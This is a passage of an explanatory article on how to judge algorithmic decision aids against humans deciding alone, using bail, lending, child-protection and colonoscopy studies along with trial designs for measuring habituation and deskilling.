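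### Bounding the tool on its own

The tool never set bail automatically in the trial, so the algorithm-alone comparison has to rely on cases where the judge's decision happened to match the tool's recommendation or be more lenient. Cases where the judge and the tool agreed cancel out, as they did for the lender. Among the cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, that leaves 195 people whom the judge released against it and 89 whom the judge treated more harshly than it advised. The court recorded how the 195 behaved, but how the 89 would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown.

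The preprint does not give the number of the 195 who reoffended. If it was 30 percent, the rate among everyone released without the tool in the earlier counts, then about 58 reoffended and 137 did not. The tool alone would have set bail for all 195, avoiding 58 failed releases but adding 137 cases of unnecessary bail. It would also have released the 89, which would have avoided 89 cases of unnecessary bail if they all would have behaved well, or added 89 failed releases if they all would have reoffended.

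| Change in errors if the tool replaced the judge (943 cases) | If none of the 89 would reoffend | If all 89 would reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary bail | +48 | +137 |
| Failed releases | −58 | +31 |
| All errors | −10 | +168 |

The tool alone sets more unnecessary bail even under the assumption most favourable to it. This would hold unless more than half of the 195 had reoffended. For failed releases and for total errors, the bounds include zero, so the tool alone could make more or fewer of either.

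The actual results follow the same pattern. For new crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that using the tool alone would lead to significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge deciding without the tool, while the difference in failed releases was generally not significant. The tool's total error rate was significantly higher only for non-white arrestees. In the abstract, they claim more broadly that replacing the judge would make decisions less accurate. That claim is too strong for new crime if both errors count equally.

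The case against the tool looks stronger for violent crime, where the preprint reports a significantly higher total error rate for the tool alone. But only about 5 percent of arrestees went on to commit a new violent crime, so almost any cash bail is unnecessary by this standard, and a harsh rule will have a high error rate. Someone who thinks a violent crime is much worse than an unnecessary bail order would not count the two equally.

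Ben-Michael and colleagues got similar results when they compared the tool alone with the judge who had seen it, which is the comparison that bears on the judge's right to override. The judge released 162 people against the tool's advice and set bail for 70 whom the tool recommended releasing. The evidence suggests that these overrides, taken together, spared people unnecessary bail. Danser and colleagues' summary compares only hearings with and without the tool, so this finding still rests on the interim data.

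### What determines the width of the bounds

Each of the 89 people with a missing outcome can move the comparison by two errors, because the judge was wrong and the tool right if the person would have behaved well, and the reverse if the person would have reoffended. The bounds on the difference in total error rate are therefore 2 × 89 = 178 errors wide, or 19 percentage points of 943 cases. With the tool, 70 such people make the bounds 140 errors wide, or 15 points of 948 cases. Like the lender's permissive overrides, the 195 and 162 releases against the recommendation add nothing to the width.

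Showing the judge the tool did not noticeably improve the judge's decisions, but it made the tool easier to evaluate. Among people for whom the tool recommends a signature bond, the share who would reoffend if released should be the same in both halves of the trial, apart from chance. The judge released 85 percent of these people without the tool and 89 percent with it, so fewer outcomes are unknown in the half with the tool. An analyst can use the data from that half to narrow the bounds for the judge without the tool as well, from 19 points to about 15.

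This calculation uses the tool's advice only as a list of recommendations, one for each case, so an analyst can substitute those of any other rule, including one that did not exist when the judge decided. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, an open language model that newer models have since overtaken. They prompted it to act as a judge in Dane County, gave it the information about each arrestee that the PSA uses, and asked for a bail decision. Llama 3 would have set substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge, with no clear difference in failed releases. This is little evidence about current models, or about what Llama 3 might have done with the police affidavit, but analysts could test a newer model without any new hearings.

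Some rules are much easier to test this way than others. A rule that set cash bail for everybody would never release anyone the judge had not released, so researchers could use the trial to compare its error rate with the judge's exactly. Evaluating a rule that released everybody would require the missing outcome of every person for whom the judge set bail, so the bounds would be about 50 points wide.

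## Which version of the algorithm should stand in for the algorithm alone?

The tool in Dane County recommended a decision for every arrestee, but many tools give only a score. Choosing a cut-off is not always enough to turn a score into a policy, because the organisation must also say what it will do about people above the cut-off and have the capacity to do it for all of them. If half of all families score above the cut-off and a child-protection agency can visit only three in ten, the agency cannot investigate everyone above the cut-off.

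People who see a score without such a rule tend to make up their own. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. An algorithm deciding alone can't do that, because it has to decide whether each child with a middling score gets an investigation.

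A recommendation can also influence people separately from the score behind it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. This complicates any comparison that moves the cut-off, because an analyst can recalculate the algorithm's decisions under the new cut-off, but the recorded human decisions still come from people who saw recommendations based on the old one.

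### Three cut-offs for the same lender

The invented lender's algorithm, as issued, grants 700 loans. The officer who sees its recommendations grants 680, so the two differ in how many loans they grant as well as who gets them.

A rate-matched algorithm removes the difference in the number of loans. The lender keeps the same scores and raises the cut-off until the algorithm grants 680 loans, which drops the 20 applicants with the lowest scores among the original 700. Suppose 8 of those 20 would have defaulted. The 12 repaid loans would have brought in 12 and the 8 defaults would have lost 32, so dropping all 20 raises the algorithm-alone total from 280 to 300, and the value of the overrides falls from 50 to 30.

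The lender could also ask which cut-off would earn the most if nobody checked the recommendations. The algorithm with that cut-off is the one that refused 45 more applicants and earned 305. This is a modest redesign, since only the cut-off changes.

| Who decides | Loans | Repaid | Defaulted | Result, thousands of dollars | Officer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm as issued | 700 | 616 | 84 | 280 | +50 |
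| Rate-matched algorithm | 680 | 604 | 76 | 300 | +30 |
| Algorithm retuned to run alone | 655 | 585 | 70 | 305 | +25 |
| Officer with the algorithm as issued | 680 | 610 | 70 | 330 | |

So 20 of the original 50 came from making fewer loans, which the lender could have done by changing one setting. The other 30 came from choosing better borrowers.

After matching, the officer's overrides amount to swapping one set of applicants for another of the same size. Suppose the officer had refused all 20 of the dropped applicants. The matched algorithm now gives the same decision as the officer on those 20, which leaves 40 applicants whom only the algorithm would approve and 40 whom only the officer would approve. Of the algorithm's 40, 12 would default, compared with 6 of the officer's. The officer has therefore replaced six defaults with six repayments, for a gain of $5,000 each, or $30,000 in total.

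When the officer and the algorithm make the same number of loans, whichever has fewer defaults earns more, however much a default costs. This isn't true of the comparison with the algorithm as issued, because the officer has 14 fewer defaults but also 6 fewer repaid loans. If each default cost only $400, the officer would save $5,600 on defaults and forgo $6,000 in repayments, so the overrides would lose a little money. Compared with the matched algorithm, they would still gain $8,400. A bank knows roughly what a default costs, but a court has no agreed value for a missed hearing or a month in jail, so it has more reason to want a comparison that doesn't need one.

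Matching can also leave fewer outcomes missing. Here the lender would have to guess how 40 rather than 60 refused applicants would have behaved. The bounds on the value of the overrides narrow from between −50 and +250 to between −30 and +170, a range that still includes zero.

### Matching the algorithm to each judge

Angelova and colleagues applied this idea to 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for things like age and criminal record, and gives each defendant one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with the highest new-arrest score, about 16 percent of cases, and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

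An override of this kind can mean two things, as NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) explains. The judge may accept more or less risk than the tool's cut-off implies, or may think that this particular defendant is safer or more dangerous than the score suggests. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues give each judge a separate matched algorithm:

Judge's gap = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would release at the same release rate

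Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime before the case ends. A positive gap means the judge did worse than the algorithm.

Suppose that 14 percent of released defendants would misbehave if the tool released 84 percent of all defendants, and 12 percent would if it released only the 70 percent it scored as safest. A strict judge releases 70 percent, of whom 13 percent misbehave. That is 1 point lower than under the tool as issued, but 1 point higher than if the tool were equally strict, so the judge's gap is +1 point. Another judge also releases 70 percent but follows the tool's scores with a stricter cut-off, and so has a gap of zero despite overriding the tool many times.

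Judges' release rates in the city ranged from just above 70 percent to over 95 percent, so without matching, the results would not have separated judges' accuracy from their leniency.

### How random assignment supplies the missing outcomes

The misconduct rate among defendants a judge released is on record, but the rate under the algorithm depends partly on how defendants the judge jailed would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues assumed first that none of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, then that all of them would have. Across these two extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

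They narrowed this range by using the fact that judges worked rotating shifts, so that defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less at random. The method works like this:

1. Choose a cut-off and take everyone who scores at or below it. The algorithm would release all of these people, so its misconduct rate is simply the share of them who would misbehave if released. Random assignment makes that share the same for every judge, apart from chance.
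2. Look at how many of these people each judge released and how many of those misbehaved. A judge who released all of them would reveal the missing number directly.
3. If no judge did, draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. If judges who release 80 percent see 12 percent misbehave, and judges who release 90 percent see 13 percent, the line reaches 14 percent at full release.
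4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate in use among the judges, and then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same rate.

The method allows judges to differ in how well they predict misconduct, whereas a common alternative effectively assumes they are equally good at it. The method does assume that the line continues in the same direction beyond the data. The extension is often short, because at the lower cut-offs at least one judge usually released everybody. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used worst-case assumptions for the rest, their main result hardly changed.

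### What the bail study found

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the matched algorithm, with a standard error of half a point. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. With the shorter extension, at least 87 percent did worse. These figures come from Angelova and colleagues' 2023 working paper, and the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same 90/10 split.

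The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the top tenth reliably, but the differences between judges are not just luck. Judges who did well against the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. Better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience and politics, but they were less likely to be former police officers.

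Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing people at random. This result needs more caution because it is very sensitive to small errors. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released misbehaved, whereas the extended line implies a rate of only 14.7 percent if all defendants had been released. For both figures to be right, the people in jail would have had to be much safer, with a misconduct rate of about 9 percent. That is possible, but if the true figure for all defendants were 16.7 percent, two standard errors higher, the rate among those in jail would be about 21 percent, and the judges as a group would be doing better than chance.

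Money bail may explain part of the pattern. The study counts people as detained if they stayed in jail because they could not pay bail, and as released if they paid. Release therefore depends partly on whether a defendant has the cash, which a judge can only guess. The algorithm-alone policy avoids this problem because the tool never recommends money bail. Judges in the weaker group set money bail more often, and did particularly badly when they did. Some of the algorithm's advantage may come from the rule attached to the score, which allows release or detention but not money bail, rather than from the score's ability to rank defendants. Judges who had to follow the same rule might look better.

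A judge might also care about things that the misconduct rate ignores. By law, bail judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes the measure fairer here than it would be at sentencing. With each kind of misconduct weighted by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. When Angelova and colleagues grouped defendants by race, age, education level or charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

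### For and against matching rates

The argument for matching is that it isolates the skill of telling risky cases from safe ones. If a judge accepts more or less risk to the public than the tool's cut-off allows, more data on misconduct won't settle which level is right. A court can also change the cut-off whenever it likes, but it can't as easily give the tool a good judge's ability to assess people.

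But sometimes the human corrects a bad cut-off. Consider an officer who ranks applicants exactly as the algorithm does but refuses the 45 with the lowest accepted scores, because too many of them default. This officer adds 25 compared with the algorithm as issued, but nothing compared with a rate-matched algorithm. Zero is the right answer if the lender would have raised the cut-off anyway, but not if it would have automated the process with the old cut-off or would never have noticed the problem without the officer's refusals. Even then, the lender needs to learn the right cut-off only once, unless it keeps changing, as it might in a recession.

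Matching can also make a human look too good. An overly cautious officer might grant only 400 loans, of which 20 default, and earn 380 − 80 = 300. If 28 of the 400 applicants the algorithm rates safest would default, the matched algorithm earns 372 − 112 = 260. The officer comes out 40 ahead only because matching limits the algorithm to 400 loans too. If it were retuned to run alone, the algorithm would earn 305, which is 5 more than the officer.

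| Officer | Result | Against the algorithm as issued | Against the rate-matched algorithm | Against the retuned algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer in the original example | 330 | +50 | +30 | +25 |
| Follows the scores with a better cut-off | 305 | +25 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses well but lends too little | 300 | +20 | +40 | −5 |

Angelova and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. A comparison at the old release rate doesn't show what would happen if judges could choose a different rate once the algorithm was ranking the defendants. A judge who trusted the ranking might release more people for the same amount of misconduct, and the comparison misses that benefit.

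The old rate may not be stable, either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and soon returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little. An analyst who matched the algorithm to a judge's release rate from just before an election would be comparing it with a temporary policy.

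Besides, a court would choose one cut-off for everybody rather than run 62 versions of an algorithm, each as strict or lenient as the judge it replaced. At the same overall release rate, a single cut-off would release more of the low scorers whom strict judges now detain and fewer of the high scorers whom lenient judges now release. If the scores rank people correctly, misconduct should fall somewhat further than the judge-by-judge comparison suggests. The extra drop would probably be small in this city, because misconduct rises only slowly as the cut-off is loosened.

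### When capacity sets the rate

In child protection, there is less choice about matching the rate, because an agency has a limited number of investigators. Grimon and Mills ran a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams investigated about 30 percent of reports. For a random subset of the 4,681 children, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would go into foster care within two years. The score came without a recommendation and drew mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. It did not include the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud.

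Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, or 0.03 fewer per child from a base of 0.17. The p-value for this difference was 0.068, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. (The abstract of an earlier version by Grimon and Mills gave 29 percent.) A broader harm index, which combines six kinds of hospital visit often linked to maltreatment, was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046).

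The teams seem to have got these results by becoming better at recognising which children they could safely leave alone, since the children they did not investigate came to less harm afterwards than uninvestigated children did without the tool. They were not following the score, as they investigated the same share of children as before and were no more likely to investigate those with high scores. Their notes also referred more often to family structure and to what was new or urgent in the report. Supervisors followed a score more closely in a trial in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found that showing them the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment.

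### Four groups of children

To estimate what using the Colorado score alone would have achieved, Grimon and Mills had to invent a decision rule, which was to investigate the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They applied this rule to the children whose teams had not seen the score, which sorted those children into four groups.

| | Rule would investigate | Rule would not investigate |
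|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Use the recorded outcome | Assume the child would have done just as well without an investigation |
| Workers did not investigate | Reduce the recorded harm by an assumed benefit, and try many values | Use the recorded outcome |

In the top right-hand group, the rule would withhold an investigation that took place. Grimon and Mills assume withholding it would do no damage, which favours the algorithm. In the bottom left-hand group, the rule would add an investigation. They assume each added investigation lowers the harm index by a fixed amount, which they vary, but never below the level of a child with no relevant hospital visits.

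Under this set-up, the algorithm can't do worse than unaided workers, because its outcomes are the same as theirs in three of the groups and the same or better in the fourth. The calculation therefore can't show whether the algorithm would beat the human-alone policy, but it can test human-plus-algorithm against an optimistic version of the algorithm alone.

Human-plus-algorithm did slightly better than the favourable rule if an investigation lowers the harm index by less than one standard deviation, and about equally well if the reduction is larger. One standard deviation would be a very large effect, since children who went into foster care differed from other children by only about half that much. But Grimon and Mills describe human-plus-algorithm as "better than, though statistically indistinguishable from" the favourable rule. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that their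 calculations show that people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation in efficiency and equity".

The abstract's claim about efficiency goes too far, although the result is better evidence than an ordinary tie. If the aided teams roughly equal the algorithm's best case, they probably beat its realistic case. The favourable assumption is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation, because together they imply that investigations greatly help the children the rule adds but do nothing for those it drops. Both policies investigate 30 percent of children, so the two groups are the same size, as in the lender's swaps. If investigations helped both groups equally, the benefits and losses would roughly cancel. The algorithm alone would then do about as well as unaided workers, and the aided teams would be ahead by the full 0.05.

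Some high-scoring children may well have more to gain from an investigation, as a defender of the algorithm could argue. Among children who scored 20 and whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team could not see the score, but only about 0.1 above when it could. An order to investigate every child who scored 20 might therefore have helped a lot before teams had the tool, but would have added much less once they were using it. The trial does not show that automation would be worse for children's health, but it gives little reason to expect it to be better.

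### Who would be investigated

The abstract's claim about equity is better supported, at least when it concerns who gets investigated, because the rule itself determines whom the agency would visit, so no outcomes are missing. Grimon and Mills found that investigating cases with scores in the top 30 percent would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than workers carried out without the tool. The gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, sex and income were all smaller when workers used the tool than they would have been under the rule, though some of these estimates are imprecise.

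A gap is not necessarily unfair. Hispanic and low-income children also suffered more harm when teams had no access to the score, which might justify more visits. But Grimon and Mills calculate that the rule, despite its extra visits, reduced harm in these groups no more than the aided workers did. Their calculation depends on the same assumptions as before about the benefits of an investigation.

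The tool may also have corrected a racial disparity in the workers' decisions. Without it, they were about 20 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. The gap was widest among children with below-average scores, at 43 points in the main regression (the paper's text gives 60). When teams could see the score, that gap almost disappeared, with no detectable increase in harm to low-scoring Black children. But the sample had only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all scores, the narrowing of the gap was not statistically significant.

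Health gaps between groups also appeared to shrink with the tool, by 55 to 82 percent depending on the group, but none of these changes was significant on its own. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a problem with a command in their statistical software. The gaps were also smaller under human-plus-algorithm than they would have been under the algorithm alone, but not significantly.

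### An algorithm built to run alone

The Colorado score's designers did not intend it to decide anything, and they left the new allegation out of it. State law requires an investigation when someone credibly reports sexual abuse of a child with no history, whose score may be low. It forbids an investigation when someone reports a family with a long history for something that isn't abuse or neglect. An agency therefore could not legally adopt the 30 percent rule. The rule is a reasonable test of how informative the score is, but a poor model of an automated agency, which would at least have to use the allegation.

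Nobody has built that system for the county, so its value is unknown. Grimon and Mills calculated a kind of upper limit by supposing that the agency could foresee which 30 percent of children would suffer the most harm and investigate them. Investigating those children would beat the aided teams if an investigation lowered the harm index by more than about half a standard deviation, again assuming that the children who were no longer investigated would be no worse off. A better algorithm might therefore do more than the teams did, but no real algorithm could come close to perfect foresight.

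For bail, Angelova and colleagues tested a redesign by training a more sophisticated machine-learning model on the same information that the city's tool uses. At the same release rates, the new model lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90 to 95 percent. This modest gain suggests that the simple points system already captured most of the predictive information in those records.

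They also trained models to imitate the judges, using the same records and each judge's own release rate. This gives another stand-in, a perfectly consistent copy of the judge that has only the information the tool has. Copies of the better judges performed almost the same as copies of the worse ones, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The better judges beat their copies, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. Good judges therefore seem to differ from bad ones in how they use information that the tool lacks.

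In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. An algorithm given data on mental health, drug use and ability to pay might capture some of what the better judges add. Until someone builds and tests one, the evidence shows only that these judges outperform an algorithm without that information.

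## Which human should stand in for the human alone?

The unaided officer at the invented lender earns $310 per applicant. That officer could be someone who has never used the algorithm, or a regular user who can't see its recommendation for this application. Or they could be someone who has lost the algorithm after years of use, or who writes down a decision just before the recommendation appears. Studies describe all four as "the human alone", but they may decide differently, and each is the right baseline for a different decision.

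| Human alone | Where researchers observe it | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Before the tool arrives, or in a group that never gets it | Whether to adopt the tool |
| Uses the tool, but can't see it in this case | Cases in which the organisation hides the output | Which cases to show it in |
| Has lost a tool they were used to | After a withdrawal or during an outage | Whether to withdraw it, and how to prepare for outages |
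| Gives a first answer just before the advice | The same case, moments earlier | How to design the interface |

### Four effects of the same tool

Wang and Baiocchi let a person's decision depend on past access to the algorithm as well as present access. Write V(past, now) for the value of a policy at some date, with 1 for access and 0 for no access. V(1,0) is then the result when people who have always had the algorithm lose it today. The paper defines four effects:

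- Global effect: τ = V(1,1) − V(0,0), always having the algorithm compared with never having it.
- Immediate effect: δ = V(0,1) − V(0,0), seeing it for the first time today compared with never having it.
- Habituation effect: Δ = V(1,1) − V(0,1), always having it compared with seeing it for the first time today.
- Skilling effect: λ = V(1,0) − V(0,0), losing it today compared with never having had it.

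The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, τ = δ + Δ. A negative skilling effect, usually called deskilling, means that people have become worse at deciding unaided.

Suppose the lender's officer earns $330 per applicant on first seeing the algorithm, but gets used to it over the next year and stops reading files closely.

| Access during the past year | Access today | Result per applicant |
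|---|---|---|
| No | No | $310 |
| No | Yes | $330 |
| Yes | Yes | $300 |
| Yes | No | $285 |

The immediate effect is 330 − 310 = +20, and the habituation effect is 300 − 330 = −30. The global effect is therefore −10, so a lender that tested the algorithm for a day would adopt it and end up worse off. The skilling effect is 285 − 310 = −25.

If a lender has already used the algorithm for a year, switching it off tomorrow would lower the result from 300 to 285, a loss of 15, even though the lender would have done better never to adopt it. Whether to withdraw it for good depends on how fast the officer's old skill returns. If it came back all at once after two months, the lender would lose 15 per applicant for those two months and gain 10 per applicant from then on, so it would break even three months later.

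Opposite signs also suggest different remedies. If an algorithm does harm at first but helps with practice, Wang and Baiocchi suggest a simpler interface or realistic training before people use it on actual cases. If the benefit fades, they suggest refresher training or showing the algorithm only where people are likely to find it useful. They also recommend interviews, because the signs can't explain why people changed. The benefit could fade in the same way for an officer who follows every recommendation and one who ignores them all.

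Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with advice that didn't adapt to them. The baseline for each case is a regular user of the system who gets no advice on that case. That user may infer something from the absence of advice, for example that the system detected no problem, which someone who has never used the system could not do.

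### What happened to endoscopists in Poland

A colonoscopy examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared how often 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The centres then switched it on for some days and off for others.

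| Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

With the AI on, detection was about 3 percentage points higher than on days with the AI off, but about 3 points lower than before the AI arrived. If these figures reflect the effect of the AI, someone who took the first comparison as the value of adopting it would get the sign wrong. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the 6-point fall in unaided detection is (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points).

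The study can't separate the immediate effect from habituation, because it left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the AI. It also had no group of endoscopists who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, Poland's screening programme stopped at the start of 2022. This freed capacity for patients on waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the fall almost unchanged, but couldn't account for every difference between the patients or for any effect of a busier schedule. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

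In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as examining hidden areas of the bowel, and that this shift need not be harmful. They recommended that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that only rigorous trials could settle the question.

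If the doctors in a trial's control group use AI on other days, their unaided performance may have declined, which makes the AI look better. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the control groups had lost 6 points through regular AI use, the gain over doctors who had never used AI would be about 2 points. Nobody has shown that they lost that much, and doctors who were new to AI when a trial began would have had less time to lose skill.

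Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before they used AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

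| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced group was no better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The experienced group's odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower afterwards, with a confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. The Polish study's best estimate was a 31 percent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The two measures differ, but a decline of that size looks unlikely in Norway.

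Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had AI at all, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once AI is completely withdrawn. But the Norwegian study also lacked a group that never used AI. Its inexperienced doctors gained many months of practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

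Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Here too, growing experience could have masked a loss. A letter about this study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that endoscopists without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The hospital did not assign patients at random, so the AI may not be responsible, but the result is a reason to doubt that a higher adenoma detection rate always means a better examination.

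The evidence for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore weak. For trainees, the question is whether they ever learn to detect adenomas well without AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five trials in which AI improved detection while it was in use, and names trainees' later performance without AI as the priority for research.

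### Why showing the tool in every other case can mislead

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, at least some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6 percent) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or lasted after people lost access to it. An AI tool found and screened the papers and extracted the data. Wang then checked the data and reclassified 36 trials on this question, so the count depends heavily on that check.

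Fifty-two of the trials randomised individual decisions, as the Dane County trial did. This makes the assisted and unassisted cases comparable, but the person deciding them is neither a full user nor someone who has never used the tool. If the lender's officer saw the algorithm in half of all cases for a year, and half the exposure caused half the change, the officer would earn 315 with it (midway between 330 and 300) and 297.5 without it (midway between 310 and 285). Even with more cases, the trial would show a gain of 17.5, while the true effect of adoption is a loss of 10.

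Wang and Baiocchi work out the error for three ways people might adapt, assuming that the algorithm does better than a coin toss and that having used it doesn't affect the decisions people make without it.

| What repeated use does | Case-by-case trial, compared with full use |
|---|---|
| Automation bias grows: people follow the algorithm more | Understates the benefit |
| Alert fatigue grows: people follow it less after seeing its mistakes | Overstates the benefit |
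| Calibration improves: people learn when to trust it | Understates the benefit |

To illustrate automation bias, suppose the algorithm is right 80 percent of the time. At first, seeing its advice makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow it. Seeing it in every case eventually adds another 20 points, but seeing it in half of the cases, as in a trial, adds only 10. Following the algorithm is right 80 percent of the time and going against it is right 20 percent of the time, so each 10 points of extra agreement raises accuracy by 6 points. The trial would eventually measure a gain of 12 points, whereas full use would bring 18.

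Automation bias makes people more accurate in this model because they are no more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a right one, so deferring more can only help. If people used to catch errors and gradually stopped, as the lender's officer did, a case-by-case trial would overstate the benefit instead. Whether the trial overstates or understates the benefit therefore depends on what people know that the algorithm doesn't.

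In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) study how a trial's design can change the way people respond to a tool. Suppose a tool recommends cash bail 20 percentage points more often than two identical judges would set it on their own. When a judge disagrees with the tool, the chance that the judge follows it rises linearly from 50 percent, if the judge saw it in no past cases, to 90 percent, if the judge saw it in all of them. Two trials each show the tool in half of all cases. In the first, both judges see it in half of their cases, so they follow it in 70 percent of disagreements, and it raises their use of cash bail by 14 points. In the second, one judge always sees it and the other never does, so the judge who sees it follows it in 90 percent of disagreements, and the measured effect is 18 points.

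A case-by-case trial can also overstate the effect of full use, because a judge who can deal with only so many high-risk warnings may start ignoring them when they become frequent. Researchers influence how frequent the warnings are by choosing the cut-off, since a lower one produces more. They also choose which algorithm to test, and people may lose trust in a less accurate one if they learn how cases turn out.

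Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases affected later ones in the Dane County data and found no significant evidence that they did. Raji and Liu object that the test reshuffles the order of the cases but keeps the share of cases with the tool at about half, so it can't detect a change caused by that share. Their simulations with these data show that the design could matter a great deal. But the simulations assume that judges respond to exposure, so they can't show whether this judge did.

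### Starting and stopping at different times

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people to different histories of access. Some people have the algorithm throughout and some never have it. Others start without it and get it at staggered dates, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered dates. The paper calls this a stepped double wedge design. At the start of month six, for example, researchers could make these comparisons:

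- Global: people who have had the algorithm from the start, against people who have never had it.
- Immediate: people who get it that month, against people who have never had it.
- Habituation: people who have had it from the start, against people who get it that month.
- Skilling: people who lose it that month, against people who have never had it.

Everyone in these comparisons is deciding in the same month, so a change such as the suspension of a screening programme would affect all the groups, unlike in the Polish study.

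The design needs many people, since each history needs its own group. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, it needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when past exposure mattered a lot, and more than about 3,700 when it mattered little. With fewer people, chance differences between them added more error than the design removed. The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers.

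An organisation that only wants to know whether to adopt an algorithm can use a simpler design, in which each person either always has it or never does. This design uses everyone to estimate the global effect. If colleagues discuss the algorithm or compete for the same hospital beds, researchers may have to randomise whole sites instead. Crossover trials, in which everyone takes a turn with and without the algorithm, are riskier because people who start with it have already used it by the time they serve as the unaided group. The review includes 65 crossover trials.

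### Asking for an answer before showing the advice

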